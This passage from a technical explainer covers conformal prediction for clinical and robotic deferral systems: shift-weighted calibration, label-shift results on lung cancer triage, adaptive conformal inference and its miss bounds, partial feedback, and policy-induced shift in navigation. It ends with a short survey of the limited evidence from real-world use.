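One badly diagnosed summer photograph now raises the threshold as much as four such winter ones. The uneven weights also make the threshold less stable, as if the clinic had about 64 photographs instead of 100.

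The guarantee requires the correct weights. Here the clinic can calculate them by counting the photographs from each season, but with a new camera or a new group of patients it has to estimate how much more common each kind of photograph has become. The method also assumes that a given photograph is as likely to show eczema in summer as in winter. If the calibration set contains no summer photographs, the method has none to give extra weight to.

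A related version handles *label shift*, where diseases become more or less common but each one looks the same as before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, included it in a test on stored records of lung cancer patients. They applied models trained on one public collection to 123 patients from another, 28 of whom had died within 24 months. The system releases a patient without review if the prediction set contains only "survives", and a person reviews everyone else.

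Li and colleagues divided the patients at random 200 times. Each time, 31 patients served to correct the model's scores for the lower death rate, 31 to calibrate and 61 to test. These are the averages at α = 0.10:

| Model and method | Share of patients reviewed | Share of the patients who died whom the system released |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical data, corrected for the death rate | 42.5% | 39.0% |
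| Clinical data, class-specific thresholds | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Clinical data, label-shift method | 100% | 0% |
| Scan features, label-shift method | 8.0% | 84.5% |

The correction in the second row lowered every patient's estimated risk, which created singletons containing only "survives". Many of these belonged to patients who died. The correction still looks successful on the usual measures because it cut review by more than half and coverage barely moved, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the single threshold depends mostly on survivors, who made up 77% of the patients.

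Class-specific thresholds prevented most of these errors by sending nearly everyone to review. At this α, the calibration set must include at least nine deaths for the death threshold to be finite, but sets of 31 patients included about seven on average. When Li and colleagues used 61 patients for calibration, the system still sent 85% of patients to review.

The label-shift method was useless with one model and dangerous with the other. Its assumption probably didn't hold, since the two collections may have differed in more than their death rates. With only 28 deaths, the percentages are uncertain, and they varied widely between the random divisions.

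### Adjusting α after each outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't require a description of the change. The system keeps a working level α(t), builds each set at that level, and updates it once the right answer is known:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss).

Here α is the user's target miss rate, "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls how fast the working level adjusts. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which enlarges later sets, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels 19 hits, so the level stays steady on average only if 5% of the sets miss.

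Adding up the updates over T cases with M misses gives

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ(αT − M).

The working level can't fall below −0.0095, because at zero or less the set contains every possible answer and can't miss. So if the level starts at 0.05, the number of misses M in the first T cases is less than 0.05T + 6. That allows at most 10 misses in the first 100 cases and 55 in the first 1,000. These limits hold for any sequence of cases, even if the cases aren't exchangeable.

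But the misses can come all at once. If the first six photographs after a change all produce wrong singletons, the working level drops from 0.05 to −0.007, and the software defers at least the next 15 photographs. Those 15 hits help to repair the average, but they don't correct the results for the six patients.

In Lee's tests, adaptive conformal inference restored coverage after the severe losses, but the sets became much less informative. A system that acts only on singletons would therefore defer much more often.

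In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that predicts where pedestrians will walk and keeps a safety margin around each prediction. When conditions changed, the ordinary adaptive method repeatedly made the margin infinite, which left the robot with no permissible route. With this method, the robot reached its goal in 20% of runs and collided in 10% when moving among eight pedestrians walking in all directions.

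CoCoNav adjusts the margin itself, using both the latest error and the accumulated excess of misses. Its planner treats the margin as a penalty, so it can always propose a route, and a separate check then tests that route against the full margin. If the route fails, the robot tries slower or stopping manoeuvres, and brakes if none of them passes. With this method, the robot reached its goal in every run but collided in 20% of them. In the main comparison, which used ten runs per setting, CoCoNav collided in 10% of runs in the same scenario, so the two collision rates aren't meaningfully different.

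The proof for CoCoNav again covers only the long-run average and still relies on an infinite margin when too many misses accumulate. Its upper limit on the rate of close encounters includes the share of moments when the robot has lost track of a pedestrian or no manoeuvre passes the check, and the theory does not guarantee that this share is small. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot, but they report no success or collision rates for those runs.

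### When only some outcomes become known

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback after each case on whether the prediction set contained the correct answer. In a medical deferral system, a doctor establishes the diagnosis only for the deferred cases. Nobody checks the automatic answers, so the method gets no feedback on them.

Suppose the software sorts moles into "benign" and "malignant" and gets feedback only on the cases it defers to a doctor. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so each such deferral counts as a hit and raises the working level by 0.0005. After 100 of these deferrals, the level has risen from 0.05 to 0.10 and the software defers less, regardless of how many of its automatic answers were wrong. The rise slows only when some sets become empty, because those cases also go to the doctor and count as misses. If the clinic instead hears only from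 patients whose treatment failed, every report counts as a miss, and the level falls until the software defers everything.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most online conformal methods assume the right answer is always revealed afterward. It studies a system that learns the right answer only if its prediction set contains it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses partial feedback to adapt the abstention threshold, and treats the performance of a version with full feedback as the best achievable.

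The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) relies on learning the right answer with a fixed probability. A clinic could arrange this by sending a random 5% of the automatic answers to the doctor. If the software answers 600 of 1,000 photographs and gets 30 wrong, these checks add 30 reviews and find one or two of the errors.

Each audited answer would have to count 20 times in the update to represent the answers nobody checked. A single miss would then lower the working level by 0.19 at γ = 0.01, enough to make the software defer everything for a long time. The clinic would need a much smaller γ, which would make the system adapt slowly. Late outcomes also delay adaptation. In the lung cancer study, the outcome is survival after 24 months, so an update today would reflect patients from two years ago.

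### When a new policy changes the data

Recalibrating on recent cases can fail if the system changes its behaviour at the same time. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) analyses a car that plans a route around a pedestrian. The car keeps a safety margin around the pedestrian's predicted path, and conformal calibration on recorded walks sets its size. But pedestrians react to the car. With a smaller margin, the car drives closer and they stray further from the predicted path, so the recorded walks no longer represent how they behave.

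In a simulation with a 90% target, the car started with a very large margin and collected 1,000 new walks after each change of policy. When it simply recalibrated on the latest walks, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. Coverage dropped because the walks from each round recorded how pedestrians reacted to the old policy, but the car used them to set a less cautious one.

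The remedy is to add an allowance for the change. If q is the margin from the latest walks and r the margin now in use, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much a change in the margin can alter the pedestrians' distance from their predicted paths. If the car now keeps 2 metres, the latest walks call for 1 metre and κ is 0.5, the next margin is 1.33 metres instead of 1. The margin shrinks over several rounds, and in the simulation coverage stayed on target throughout.

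κ is hard to know. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating it from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate. Their proof that the margin settles also requires κ to be below one third, though the margin still settled in their second simulation, with quadcopters, which used 0.6. Whether simple recalibration collapses depends on how strongly others react. It didn't collapse in the quadcopter simulation, because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour.

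A clinic that raises α also changes its policy. More patients receive automatic answers, and those who receive wrong ones return later with photographs that are harder to classify. Raising α in small steps and collecting new calibration cases after each one would limit the damage from a bad step, though nobody has measured κ for returning patients.

### Evidence from use

Little seems to have been published about set-based deferral in regular use. The biopsy, kidney and lung cancer studies were all *retrospective*, meaning that researchers ran the method on stored cases whose outcomes they already had. In a *prospective* study, the system would handle new cases under a rule fixed in advance, and people would have to handle its deferrals as part of their work. Olsson and colleagues call one set of biopsies a prospective validation in a figure caption, but state in their discussion that they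 did none. The physical trials of KnowNo were live but used staged tasks.

Other medical sources mostly describe what hospitals could do. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* recommends confirming uncertain predictions with a laboratory test or referring them to a specialist. It cites a test by Papangelou and colleagues in which coverage was 93.75%, against a target of 95%. The method marked 12.5% of cases as uncertain, and these included half of the model's errors. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* observes that building models to decline unusual cases is still not mainstream. In industry, the AWS guide is a vendor's proposal, not a field study.

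For software agents, the nearest evidence comes from a different kind of deferral. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 stored clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and an oversight rule decided which audits a clinician should review. Agents with similar accuracy could need different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

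The amount of review is surprisingly large for such a modest target. If a perfect reviewer took over a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits, accuracy would already rise to about 83%. The rule may have included a wide safety margin, the reviewers may have made mistakes, or the agent's confidence may have predicted its errors poorly.

A clinic could collect better evidence by first running its software silently on incoming photographs while the doctor diagnoses every patient. The clinic would then have a doctor's diagnosis for every singleton as well as every deferral, and could measure the acted-on error rate under current conditions. A silent trial can't show how automatic answers change later cases, because no patient receives one. To measure that effect, the clinic would have to let the software answer some patients and follow them up, including those who never come back.
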